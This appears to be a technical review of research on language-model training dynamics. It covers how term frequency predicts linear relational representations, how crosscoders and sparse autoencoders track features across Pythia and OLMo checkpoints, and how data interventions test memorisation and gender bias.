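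The token count of the last 7B checkpoint is uncertain. At about 4.2 million tokens per step, training would reach 2 trillion tokens at step 477,000, but the paper gives step 409,000 in one place and step 550,000 in another. The counts for that checkpoint could be off by around 15%, too little to affect thresholds rounded to the nearest thousand.

Models usually answered accurately on the relations they represented linearly. In the finished OLMo models, causality and accuracy with five worked examples were within 11 percentage points of each other on average. The clearest exception was naming a star's constellation, where OLMo 7B was right 84% of the time but causality was 44%. The average star and constellation co-occurred 21 times in the whole corpus, so a model can learn facts from few mentions without representing them linearly. For matching foods to countries, causality was higher than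 accuracy, at 65% when accuracy was still 42%.

### Estimating another model's training data

If linearity follows frequency, measuring linearity should reveal something about a model's training data even when the developer keeps it private. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how often a term appeared in training. Its inputs were the faithfulness and causality scores, the language model's accuracy, and the probability the language model assigned to the right answer. They tested the random forest on relations it had not been trained on and counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

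Within OLMo 7B, about 70% of the estimates for objects were correct. Estimates based on accuracy and probability alone were typically off by a factor of about 67, and adding the linearity scores reduced this to about 8.

The table shows the percentage of frequency estimates that were within a factor of ten of the true value when the method was applied to a model it had not been fitted on. The baseline always guesses the average frequency.

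| What it estimates | Fitted on, tested on | With linearity scores | Accuracy and probability only | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | OLMo, GPT-J | 65 | 42 | 31 |
| Object count | GPT-J, OLMo | 49 | 41 | 41 |
| Co-occurrence count | OLMo, GPT-J | 76 | 66 | 57 |
| Co-occurrence count | GPT-J, OLMo | 68 | 60 | 67 |

Only the first row shows a large improvement. In the last row, the method does no better than guessing the average. It is odd that the method predicts object counts better than co-occurrence counts, since co-occurrence counts correlate best with causality. Merullo and colleagues suggest that co-occurrence counts cluster so tightly around their average that guessing the average is hard to beat.

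Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the method estimated 5,826 when given Prince William as the subject and 131 when given Prince Harry. For the constellation Boötes, the estimate was 346 times too high. The method might show that a closed model was trained on a lot of text about a topic, but it would be poor evidence of how often any single name appeared.

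### A partial re-test on Olmo 3

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) measured 28 relations from the same dataset in Olmo 3 7B and compared them with document counts from the model's three published training mixes. The comparison was a baseline for another idea, not an attempt to replicate the 2025 result, and its methods differ from the earlier study's in several ways.

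| | Merullo and colleagues | Rohweder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OLMo 7B and 1B, eight checkpoints each | Olmo 3 7B, finished model |
| Linearity score | causality | faithfulness |
| Counting unit | training sequence | document |
| Type of correlation | Pearson (of values) | Spearman (of ranks) |
| Co-occurrence | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Subject count | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Object count | 0.59 | 0.57 |

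Frequency still predicts linearity in the newer model, but less well, and the object's count predicts it at least as well as the co-occurrence count. However, 28 relations are too few to show that the order has reversed. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.46 runs from about 0.1 to 0.7, and the interval around 0.57 overlaps most of it. The original ranking is uncertain for the same reason, since treating the 24 relations as the sample gives overlapping intervals of roughly 0.62 to 0.92 for co-occurrence and 0.35 to 0.84 for subjects.

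Rohweder and colleagues found a measure that predicted the faithfulness of a relation's linear map better than any of the counts did. They put a subject such as "France" in the neutral prompt "France is known for" and used Jacobians to read out what the model was poised to output next. The higher this readout ranked the relation's answer, the more faithful the linear map was, with a correlation of 0.74, even though the readout used no information about the relation. In Pythia 6.9B, the same correlation was 0.50.

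They suggest that a relation is linear when its answer is among the things most strongly associated with the subject. Frequent co-occurrence could be one source of that association. A country and its capital often appear together, and the capital is also part of what the country is known for. But a person is rarely known for their father, even when the father is well documented. The linear map agreed with the model 87.5% of the time for capitals and only 7.5% for fathers.

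They also found that the number of possible answers affects faithfulness. The map for guessing the gender of a first name was faithful partly because there are only two answers. For people's universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so the map could match that token without encoding where anyone had studied. A relation with few possible answers will usually have common answers too, which may partly explain why object counts predict faithfulness.

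The choice of linearity score is another source of disagreement. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) tested linearity without Jacobians and found that it varied between models, between layers and with the phrasing of the relation. A replication of the frequency result would need to keep the prompts and layers fixed, or show that the correlation holds when they change.

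### Term frequency and accuracy in Pythia

In the paper that introduced Pythia, Biderman and colleagues examined when during training a model begins to perform better on problems that involve common terms. They used addition and multiplication problems and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For each checkpoint, they counted terms only in the data that the deduplicated models had been trained on by then.

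"Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling" reports a "phase change" after step 65,000, or 136 billion tokens, when accuracy began to correlate with term frequency in models with at least 2.8B parameters. According to the paper, this correlation was absent at earlier checkpoints and mostly absent in smaller models throughout training.

In their own multiplication results, the change appears more gradual. The problems multiply a number from 0 to 99 by a number from 1 to 50. For prompts with four worked examples, the table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between problems whose first number is in the most common tenth and those where it is in the rarest tenth.

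| Step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The gap was already about 30 points at step 39,000 in both large models. In the 12B model, more than half of the total increase came before step 65,000. The difference between model sizes is much clearer than any change at a particular step. That difference also depends on the prompt. When the prompt had no worked examples, the 2.8B model's gap stayed between 4 and 11 points.

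The gap is hard to attribute to frequency alone. Small and round numbers are probably both the most common in text and the easiest to multiply, since multiplying by 1 or 10 only requires knowing a simple rule. A large model that has learned some arithmetic would therefore show a gap even if frequency had no effect. Comparing numbers of similar difficulty but different frequency would be a better test. The 2.8B counts may also be wrong, because this "deduplicated" model may have been trained on the standard Pile, but that would change the ranking of the numbers very little.

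### How both results can hold

The two studies appear at first to conflict, because frequency predicts linearity in OLMo from the first checkpoint tested, at 41 billion tokens, but reportedly starts to predict accuracy in Pythia only after 136 billion.

The two results differ partly because they measure different things. A linear map for capitals describes how the model recalls one stored fact, while multiplying 37 by 24 takes calculation as well as familiarity with the numbers. A model that can't do the task yet will fail on common and rare terms alike, so its accuracy won't differ between them. Pythia models below 1B parameters mostly remained unable to do the task, while the OLMo models and GPT-J all have at least 1B.

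For the general-knowledge questions, a fixed threshold alone would produce a correlation between frequency and accuracy that appears late in training. If a model needed to read a fact 2,000 times to recall it, a fact that appears once every 50 million tokens would reach that count at 100 billion tokens, or about step 48,000 in Pythia. A fact ten times rarer would need a trillion tokens, more than three times what Pythia was trained on. Early in training, almost every fact is below the threshold, so accuracy is low for common and rare facts alike. The correlation appears once the common facts have crossed the threshold and the rare ones have not. These numbers are only an illustration, because Merullo and colleagues estimated their thresholds for linearity and for averages over whole relations, not for recalling single facts.

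### Single words first, then pairs

Frequency also affects what a model learns first. Before a model has learned any facts, its predictions first match the frequencies of single tokens, then those of token pairs. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes this order in earlier models, and Pythia's closely spaced early checkpoints made it possible to find when in training each stage occurs.

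Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, generated two kinds of random text from counts in the Pile. In the first, each token is drawn independently at its usual frequency. In the second, each token depends only on the one before it. A model that has learned only pair frequencies would predict the second kind as well as possible, while a model whose predictions depend on grammar and meaning would do worse.

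Pythia's loss on these texts fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, or 0.13 to 0.54 billion tokens. The low point came earlier for single-token text than for pair text. The loss then rose until about step 1,000, as the models began to predict more structure than the random text contained, and fell again afterwards. The second fall probably has a different cause. In the 12B model at later checkpoints, the loss also fell from the beginning of a sequence to its end, so the model was inferring the type of text from the context. Belrose and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. Changing the seed barely changed the curves, and a longer learning-rate warm-up did not consistently change their shape.

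This timing fits with that of induction heads, which start to strengthen in Pythia between about 0.5 and 1 billion training tokens. Models therefore learn which tokens usually follow which others before they learn to copy what followed a token earlier in the same text.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found the same order on real sentences. Their 1,418 checkpoints include every size of Pythia from 14M to 12B. After checking that none of the test sentences were in the training data, they used infini-gram to count sequences of one to five words. They tried to predict the probability a model gives each word, using the word's frequency, its probability after the preceding four words, and its similarity in meaning to the rest of the sentence.

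This simple formula explained the most variation, between 86% and 98% depending on the model, when the influence of single-word frequency peaked. Its accuracy then dropped as the models learned more. It still explained at least half of the variation at every checkpoint after step 32 in nearly all Pythia models, and after steps 128 and 64 in the 14M and 31M models respectively. Larger models moved further away from single-word frequency than smaller ones.

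As a control, they repeated the analysis for Pythia with counts from OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, in place of the Pile, and the fit hardly changed. Common words have similar frequencies in any large English corpus, so a close fit shows that a model follows the statistics of English, but not that it follows those of its own training data in particular. Testing the second claim requires items whose frequency differs a lot between corpora.

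Such curves can also mislead about the order of learning. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* points out that a model learning only single-word frequencies will also move closer to the pair frequencies, because the two overlap. The first improvement on pairs is therefore not evidence that the model has learned any pairs. The later low point in the curve is better evidence.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) retrained OLMo 2 1B from the beginning and tested it every 200 steps up to step 1,000, because OLMo's public checkpoints start too late to show these early steps. The tasks ask the model to compare two things, such as the areas of two countries or the birth years of two people. At step 200, the model already relied mainly on a heuristic based on how often the names appear in the training data.

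### What would count against a threshold

Merullo and colleagues make a weaker claim in their abstract than in their conclusion. In the abstract, they write that linear maps form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold, which allows for exceptions below it. In the conclusion, they write that frequencies below the threshold will not produce such maps. A rare relation with high causality would refute only the stronger claim, while a common relation with persistently low causality would count against both.

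It's also unclear whether there is a threshold or a steady improvement with frequency, since a steadily rising curve would cross 0.9 at some point too. Repeating the analysis with cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.8 would help, because the corresponding counts would lie closer together with a real threshold than with a gradual slope.

A relation's average count doesn't show how unevenly its pairs occur. If one pair in a relation of 24 occurs 24,000 times and the others never occur, the average is 1,000, the same as if every pair had occurred 1,000 times. This may matter less than it seems for ranking relations. In Rohweder and colleagues' data, a count that gives less weight to the most common pairs had nearly the same correlation with faithfulness as the average did (0.42 compared with 0.46). But it matters a great deal for finding out how often a particular fact has to appear.

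A strict frequency threshold looks doubtful for single facts. *LMEnt* (2025) counts how often a fact's subject and answer appear together in each 20,000-step stretch of training, and checks which facts the model gains or loses over that stretch. The model learned about 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times, and forgot about 5% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. These figures are for correct answers, so linear maps may behave differently. The model was also more accurate when the text named both the subject and the answer explicitly, which suggests that facts with equal counts may differ in how easy they are to learn.

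Co-occurrence works best as a stand-in when a fact connects two names. For eight commonsense relations, such as the link between researching history and being a historian, its correlation with causality in OLMo 7B was only 0.42. Text can explain what a historian does without using either phrase. Batch Search records the positions of terms, so a researcher could check whether pairs that appear close together matter more than pairs at opposite ends of a sequence.

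A common cause is harder to rule out. Both causality and the running counts rise during training, which may explain part of the 0.82 correlation if it pools all eight checkpoints. Calculating the correlation separately for each checkpoint would remove that part. Other factors could also contribute, since well-known subjects tend to have more text of every kind about them, and relations differ in their number of possible answers. Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions without retraining models on changed data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind, from OLMo models of 4M to 4B parameters trained on data with artificial tasks inserted. The models developed more features relevant to a task when the task was more frequent and when the model was larger.

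The 2025 result suggests that larger models need fewer co-occurrences, but it covers only three models. OLMo 1B needed about four times as many as OLMo 7B. However, GPT-J needed twice as many as OLMo 7B despite being nearly the same size, so the corpus, the counting method or the length of training must also matter. Comparing the 1B and 7B models of OLMo 2 at equal token counts in stage 1 would be a cleaner test of the effect of size.

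The most direct test would split the pairs in a single relation by how often they co-occur. A researcher could choose a checkpoint of OLMo 7B at which half of the country and capital pairs have co-occurred well over 1,000 times and the other half well under, then measure causality separately for each half. Both halves would share the same relation, prompt, type of answer and stage of training. If the rare pairs scored as high as the common ones, their own counts could not be what makes the relation linear.

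## Tracking learned features from one checkpoint to the next

Researchers can follow an attention head such as L4.H4 through training because it stays in the same place in the network, but they find features by fitting a dictionary to the model's activations. If they fit separate dictionaries at steps 1,000 and 2,000, nothing links feature 300 in the first to any feature in the second. A claim that a feature appeared at some step therefore depends on a rule for matching features across dictionaries.

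### Why separate dictionaries don't line up

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector *x* from a few entries in a large dictionary. Its encoder gives every feature *i* a strength *f_i*, which is zero for most features on most tokens. Its decoder holds one direction *d_i* per feature and adds them up:

*x̂* = Σ *f_i d_i* + *b*.

Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² plus a penalty on the strengths, which keeps the number of active features low.

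Many different dictionaries can do this about equally well. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds learn partly different features, so a feature missing from a later dictionary may still exist in the model. One remedy is to match features after training the dictionaries. *Sparse Features Through Time* reports successful matches between separate dictionaries for checkpoints of Pythia 70M, with simpler features appearing earlier. Later studies found that feature directions turn during training, which makes matching by direction harder.

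### Carrying a dictionary forward

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoid having to match features between checkpoints by starting each autoencoder from the previous one. Their method, SAE-Track, trains an autoencoder on the first checkpoint with 300 million tokens. For each later checkpoint, it copies the previous autoencoder and adjusts it with 5 to 15 million tokens. Each feature therefore keeps the same number throughout.

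They applied this to deduplicated Pythia models with 160M, 410M and 1.4B parameters and to two GPT-2 models. Features for single tokens, such as "century", were already present in the untrained network. Features for concepts, such as one that responds to both "authentication" and "getRole()", formed gradually. Some features also became more specific. One responded at first to every use of "firm", but by the end only to "firm" meaning a company.

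To measure how far a feature had formed, Xu and colleagues took the 25 or so pieces of text that activate it most in the finished model. At each checkpoint *t*, they calculated

*M*(*t*) = average similarity among those activations − average similarity among random activations.

*M* started low and rose smoothly for concept features, but was high from the start for token features. A high starting value doesn't require any learning, because even a network with random weights will produce similar vectors for all 25 texts if they end in the same word.

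In its simplest form, this measure uses the model's own activations at each checkpoint, so the gradual rise can't be an artefact of copying dictionaries forward. However, it misses features that formed and later disappeared, because the texts come from the finished model's features. A drop in the measure can also be misleading. Early in the training of one GPT-2 model, nearly all activations briefly pointed the same way, which raised the random baseline to almost 1 and lowered *M* to almost zero for every feature.

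Copying forward could still distort the tracked directions, since early features might occupy entries that later ones need. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure backwards from the final checkpoint and found the same overall pattern. In the original forward series, the features' directions often kept changing after their meanings had settled. The researchers also warn that their method can't strictly follow each initial feature to the end, because features merge and change meaning.

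### One dictionary for every checkpoint

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for all the chosen checkpoints together. The same text goes through each checkpoint *t*, which gives activations *a_t*. Each checkpoint has its own encoder *E_t*, and their outputs combine into one set of strengths:

*f* = σ(Σ_t *E_t a_t* + *b*),

where σ sets weak values to zero. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, with a direction *d_{i,t}* for every feature, and rebuilds its activations as

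*â_t* = Σ_i *f_i d_{i,t}* + *c_t*.

The loss is

*L* = Σ_t ‖*a_t* − *â_t*‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i Ω(*f_i* ‖*d_{i,t}*‖).

The left-hand sum is the reconstruction error. The right-hand sum penalizes every contribution a feature makes at every checkpoint, with λ setting the strength of the penalty and Ω its shape. If a feature doesn't help with reconstruction at some checkpoint, shrinking its decoder there lowers the loss. The length of *d_{i,t}*, called the decoder norm, therefore serves as a measure of how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint *t*.

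Here are three invented features, with 0.3 as the threshold for being present:

| Feature | Step 512 | Step 1,000 | Step 4,000 | Step 143,000 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | appears between steps 1,000 and 4,000, then grows |
| B | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | present throughout |
| C | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 | disappears between steps 1,000 and 4,000 |

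Feature A adds a vector of length 0.2 at step 1,000 and 1.6 at step 4,000 on a token where its strength is 2. Doubling all of A's strengths and halving all of its norms would leave the loss unchanged, so it makes sense to compare A's norms across checkpoints but not with B's norms.

The loss does not depend on the order of the checkpoints, and shuffling them would only relabel the decoders. So if a decoder norm rises smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, the method did not impose that smoothness.

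### When features appear in Pythia

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders with up to 98,304 features on the middle layers of Pythia 160M and 6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and rose either abruptly or slowly. Given the checkpoint spacing, these features could have begun to form anywhere between steps 512 and 2,000.

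Ge and colleagues report that most features in the later group lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints they sampled, which is different from 60% of training. To pass 60%, a feature has to last for at least 20 checkpoints, and only 20 fall at or after step 2,000. This implies that most of these features were already above the threshold by about step 2,000 and stayed there almost to the end.

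They also found that a typical feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards. But this statistic covers features that had barely begun to form. When a feature's decoder is close to zero, its direction has little effect on the loss and can be almost anything, and two arbitrary directions in 768-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. The slower rotation after step 1,000 is better evidence of real change.

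In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the preceding token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. An induction feature here is a dictionary entry that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated pair but not the first. It can appear long after the induction heads that make this response possible, which form in Pythia within the first few thousand steps.

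To connect features with behaviour, Ge and colleagues ranked features by their estimated effect on subject-verb agreement, induction and indirect objects, then removed the top ones. Removing a few dozen disrupted each task, and for agreement they showed that removing random features had much less effect. Keeping only the top features restored performance on most tasks but not on indirect objects. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first in training, and features that mark the end of the intervening phrase appeared later. Several of these were the largest contributor at different points in training, much as different heads are in the indirect-object circuit.

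### Measuring effects instead of norms

A feature can have a large norm and still not affect the output, because later layers may not use its direction. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore dated features by their effects on the output. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1.1B. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed most, which for Pythia were steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000.

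Their tests use sentence beginnings with one correct and one incorrect verb form. A feature's indirect effect, IE, is how much the model's preference for the correct form falls when the feature is set to zero. Its relative effect at checkpoint *c* is

|IE_c| / Σ |IE|, summed over the checkpoints in the crosscoder.

A feature with effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 at three checkpoints belongs mainly to the last.

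Calculating IE exactly for every feature would take too long, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated it from gradients and checked the ten most important features for each test by ablation. Across the Pythia comparisons, relative effects had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the ablation results, compared with 0.787 for relative decoder norms. The norms did worst on one kind of sentence between steps 64 and 512, where their correlation was 0.316, compared with 0.934 for relative effects. In OLMo between 4 and 33 billion tokens, norms did slightly better than relative effects (0.941 against 0.915). Each correlation is rough because it uses only ten features, and choosing those features by estimated effect favours the effect-based score. Norms are usable as a first pass, but they are least reliable early in training, when most features appear.

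The relative effect discards the sign, so a feature that pushes towards the wrong verb at step 512 and equally hard towards the right one at step 2,000 would score 0.5 at each checkpoint and count as shared. This could plausibly happen, because copying heads in Pythia 160M do change from harmful to helpful on indirect objects.

At step 512, Pythia's important features included detectors for word endings such as "-ists" and for the words "man" and "woman". By step 2,000 it had features for plural nouns that describe people, and the final model had one for nouns formed from verbs. The features changed between the last two checkpoints even though benchmark accuracy hardly did. In BLOOM, features for single languages gave way to features shared between languages, mostly those written in Latin script, with Arabic and Hindi sharing fewer.

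### How the method can create or hide a birth date

#### The sparsity penalty

The penalty can make a feature seem to appear later than it does. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length *s*, and the crosscoder learns a length *c* for it. With the simplest penalty, it minimises (*s* − *c*)² + λ*c*, which gives *c* = *s* − λ/2, or zero if *s* is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, true lengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 at three checkpoints become 0, 0.1 and 0.8, so the feature seems to appear at the second checkpoint although it was already present at the first.

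Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for large contributions, so it shrinks strong features less. For small contributions it still behaves almost like the simple penalty, and a feature's contribution is small when it first appears.

#### The shared dictionary

Sharing can also make a feature look older than it is. For example, a feature for groups of people may respond to the word "people" in half of its cases, while an early checkpoint represents only the word. Since all checkpoints share the same strengths, the early decoder can reduce its error by using part of the direction for "people". The decoder's norm will then be above zero before the model has the concept.

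Ge and colleagues checked their norms by training linear probes on each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. Probe error and norm had an average correlation of −0.867, so the norm tracks how easily the feature can be read from the activations. But the probes' labels came from the same crosscoder, and a probe that recognised only "people" would also do fairly well.

One concept can also be spread over several dictionary entries. In the largest dictionary for Pythia 160M, Ge and colleagues found three features for long repeated passages, each active in a separate period of training. After step 2,000, exactly one such feature was active at almost every checkpoint, but larger dictionaries divided the concept among more entries. Someone tracking only one of these entries would see it suddenly appear and later suddenly disappear, even though the model represented the concept throughout.

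This may also explain an odd result from Pythia 1B. The feature for "man" has relative effects of 0.52 at step 512, 0.01 at step 2,000 and 0.46 at the end of training. The model could have lost the feature and relearned it, but another entry may have served the same function in between.

#### The choice of checkpoints

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) has the clearest test of checkpoint choice. He, Shen and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the weights of the unembedding matrix instead of to activations. This matrix has one row per token, and a crosscoder feature is a direction that the rows of a group of tokens share.

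He and colleagues fitted a dictionary to 32 checkpoints of Pythia 1B from step 0 onwards, and 24.1% of its features were strong early and then decayed. When they fitted a new dictionary to 32 checkpoints of the same model from step 256 onwards, the share fell to 0.02%. Dropping the steps before 256 from the original dictionary's curves still gave 25.4%, so the difference came from the fit and not from how they labelled the curves.

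Ge and colleagues used the same schedule of 32 checkpoints, of which 11 come before step 1,000, so about a third of their loss concerns less than 1% of training. They found nearly identical patterns when they removed every other checkpoint, but the remaining checkpoints still cover the earliest steps, so this doesn't test whether the fading features depend on those steps. The choice of early checkpoints also affects comparisons between suites. Few features in OLMo 2 7B decay early, but its first checkpoint after initialisation is at step 150, and the decaying features in Pythia no longer appear when its schedule starts late.

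#### Which controls the studies ran

| Study | Removing features | Untrained network | Time order | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | none reported | step 0 included | tracked backwards | compared with an ordinary autoencoder |
| Ge and colleagues | top features against random ones | step 0 included | order plays no part in the loss | other text, fewer checkpoints, several sizes |
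| Bayazit and colleagues | ten top features, one at a time | none, earliest is step 64 | order plays no part in the loss | three seeds |
| He and colleagues | eight features against matched random ones | step 0 included | measures of change shifted in time | late start, several sizes and penalties |

The shifting in the last row tests whether several kinds of change coincide by more than chance. He et al. combined six measures, such as how far directions rotate and how much norms change, and looked for the period when all six were high. They then shifted each measure separately along the time axis to see how often such a peak would arise by chance. In all three Pythia models, the peak fell between steps 512 and about 1,600, with *p*-values from 0.005 to 0.04. Of 21 Pythia dictionaries with different settings, 20 gave the same window. In OLMo 2 7B, the peak fell between steps 9,000 and 28,000,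 but it was not clearly above chance (*p* = 0.12).

So different dictionaries give the same period of greatest change but different shares of features that fade. A test that uses no dictionary also supports this timing in Pythia. By step 1,000, simple classifiers could recognise all 35 word categories tested, such as animals, from the 160M model's unembedding rows.

### A feature can exist before it has an effect

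Dating features by their effects introduces a further dependence, because an effect has to pass through the unembedding matrix, which is itself still learning. For a token with row *w* and a final internal vector *h*, the score is *h · w*, and between two checkpoints it changes by

Δ*h · w* + *h ·* Δ*w* + Δ*h ·* Δ*w*.

A better score can thus come from a better internal vector, a better row, or both.

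He and colleagues separated these with a linear probe on the internal vector. In Pythia 6.9B, the probe distinguished singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, when the model's choice between verb forms was still at chance. Probes on the prompt's words alone stayed near chance, so the input words alone did not explain the first probe's accuracy. Ablating a feature at step 512 might therefore show no effect even if the feature already carries the right information.

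They also trained 31M-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. The typical feature in that matrix peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. A higher rate also closed the gap between probe and output sooner, while the final losses stayed within 0.06 nats of each other. They ran each condition only once. The effect may also be weaker in larger models, because the matrix holds about 42% of the parameters in these models but about 10% in Pythia 1B.

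### Do simple features come first?

All three studies of activations report that simple features tend to precede complex ones, but the tendency is weaker than their summaries suggest. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme found in varied contexts). The correlation between this rating and the training step at which a feature peaked was 0.309, so complexity accounts for about 10% of the variation in peak timing. A feature can also peak long after it first appears.

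The annotations from Bayazit and colleagues also include some simple features that appear late in training. Two of the nine features specific to Pythia's final checkpoint respond to line breaks, as do three of the seven specific to OLMo's. The annotators didn't know which checkpoint a feature belonged to, which makes both the general trend and these exceptions more credible.

The dictionaries may miss some late features. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.03 nats at step 512, 0.16 at step 2,000 and 0.54 at the end of training. Part of the increase arises because a better model starts from a lower loss, which leaves more room for it to rise. Still, the dictionary leaves out the most at the final checkpoint, where complex features should be most common.

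Frequency could also explain the order in which features appear, since the training text contains far more examples of a common word than of a rare construction. None of these studies compared simple and complex features that occur equally often. Someone with a trained crosscoder could do so by counting how often each feature is active in the Pile, then comparing when simple and complex features of similar frequency first appear.

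## Testing causes by changing the training data

A model may form features for common words early because the words are common, or because the features are simple and help with many predictions. Looking at more checkpoints cannot show which explanation is right, because too much changes between any two of them. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, for example, a Pythia model trains on 2.1 billion tokens, its learning rate finishes warming up (at step 1,430), and many of its attention heads change together. If an induction head forms in that interval, any of these changes could be the cause. To test one of them, a researcher has to estimate what the model would have been like at step 2,000 without that change.

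A researcher can make that estimate by comparing text the model was trained on with text it was not, resuming training from a checkpoint on altered text, or training new models from scratch on text designed for the experiment. Each method gives more control over the data than the one before, but resembles the original run less.

### Using the data order as a natural experiment

Pythia's training data was in random order, so chance decided which text a model read before a given checkpoint and which it read afterwards. Lesci and colleagues used this to measure memorisation, which they define as the effect of training on a sequence on the model's ability to predict that same sequence. Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from econometrics. For text that the model read at step *g*, the effect at a later checkpoint *c* is

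effect = [*Y_c*(read) − *Y*_{*g*−1}(read)] − [*Y_c*(unread) − *Y*_{*g*−1}(unread)].

*Y* is the average log-likelihood of a sequence (its total loss with the sign reversed), and *g* − 1 is the last checkpoint before the model trained on the text. The text it did not train on comes from the Pile's validation set.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in nats per sequence:

| | Step 40,000 | Step 41,000 | Step 60,000 |
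|---|---|---|---|
| Text read between steps 40,000 and 41,000 | −5,000 | −4,960 | −4,900 |
| Text never read | −5,100 | −5,075 | −5,007 |

By step 41,000, the model has gained 40 nats on the text it was trained on and 25 on the text it was not, so training on the text added 15 nats. By step 60,000 the gains are 100 and 93, so only 7 nats of the effect remain. The two rows already differed by 100 nats before the model was trained on any text in the top row, so comparing them only at step 41,000 would overstate the effect as 115 nats.

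The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that the text in the top row would also have gained 25 nats if the model had not trained on it. Random shuffling makes this plausible. The assumption could fail if, for example, the validation set contained more computer code and the model was improving faster on code than on prose at the time. A researcher can check for this by comparing the two groups at earlier checkpoints, when the model had read neither and they should already be moving in parallel.

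Lesci and colleagues applied the method to six sizes of deduplicated Pythia, leaving out the 2.8B model because the order of its training data is in doubt. In all six, training on a sequence had a larger immediate effect early on, when the learning rate was high. The effect then faded and levelled off after about 25,000 steps, though in the 70M model it disappeared. At the end of the first pass through the corpus, memorisation was strongest for the most recent text. Lesci and colleagues suggest that small updates late in training overwrite less of what came before. The pattern in the 410M model predicted the pattern in the 12B model well.

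These results conflict with an experiment in the original Pythia paper. Biderman and colleagues counted a training sequence as memorised if the 12B model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The memorised sequences were spread evenly over training, so they concluded that order has little influence on memorisation. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different measures and statistics, probably correctly. A gain of 15 nats over 2,048 tokens is less than 0.01 nats per token, which will rarely turn a failed 32-token match into a perfect one. The exact-match count also includes text that the model could have completed without having read it.

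Difference-in-differences is the only one of the three approaches that measures an effect in the original run, and it needs no retraining. But it gives averages for groups of sequences, not results for single ones. It also requires an outcome that researchers can measure separately for text the model has trained on and text it hasn't. Memorised passages meet this requirement, and facts could too, if researchers compare those that appeared before a checkpoint with those that had yet to appear. An induction head does not, because it is either present or absent in the model as a whole and can't be measured separately for the two groups of text.

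### Swapping pronouns late in training

Biderman and colleagues also changed the training text. They repeated the last 7% of training (about 10,000 steps) for the deduplicated Pythia models with 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also repeated the last 21% (about 30,000 steps). They kept the rest of the text and its order the same.

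The researchers measured gender bias mainly with WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in different occupations. The model has to choose between "him" and "her" for one of those people. They kept only the sentences that fit a stereotype, so a score of 1 means the model always follows the stereotype and 0.5 means it has no bias. The swap lowered the score at every model size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotypes to going against them. Bias also fell on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, though its scores were noisy. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a general test of word prediction, hardly changed.

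This is good evidence that pronouns in the training text affect the score, but less clear evidence about stereotypes. The swap only changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones, so it made feminine pronouns more common overall as well as near words like "mechanic". If the test has about as many stereotypically male jobs as female ones, a model that answered "her" every time would score 0.5 and look unbiased. A general shift towards feminine pronouns can't explain why the 6.9B model scored below 0.5, but it could explain much of the fall in the smaller models' scores. Swapping pronouns in both directions would help separate the two effects.

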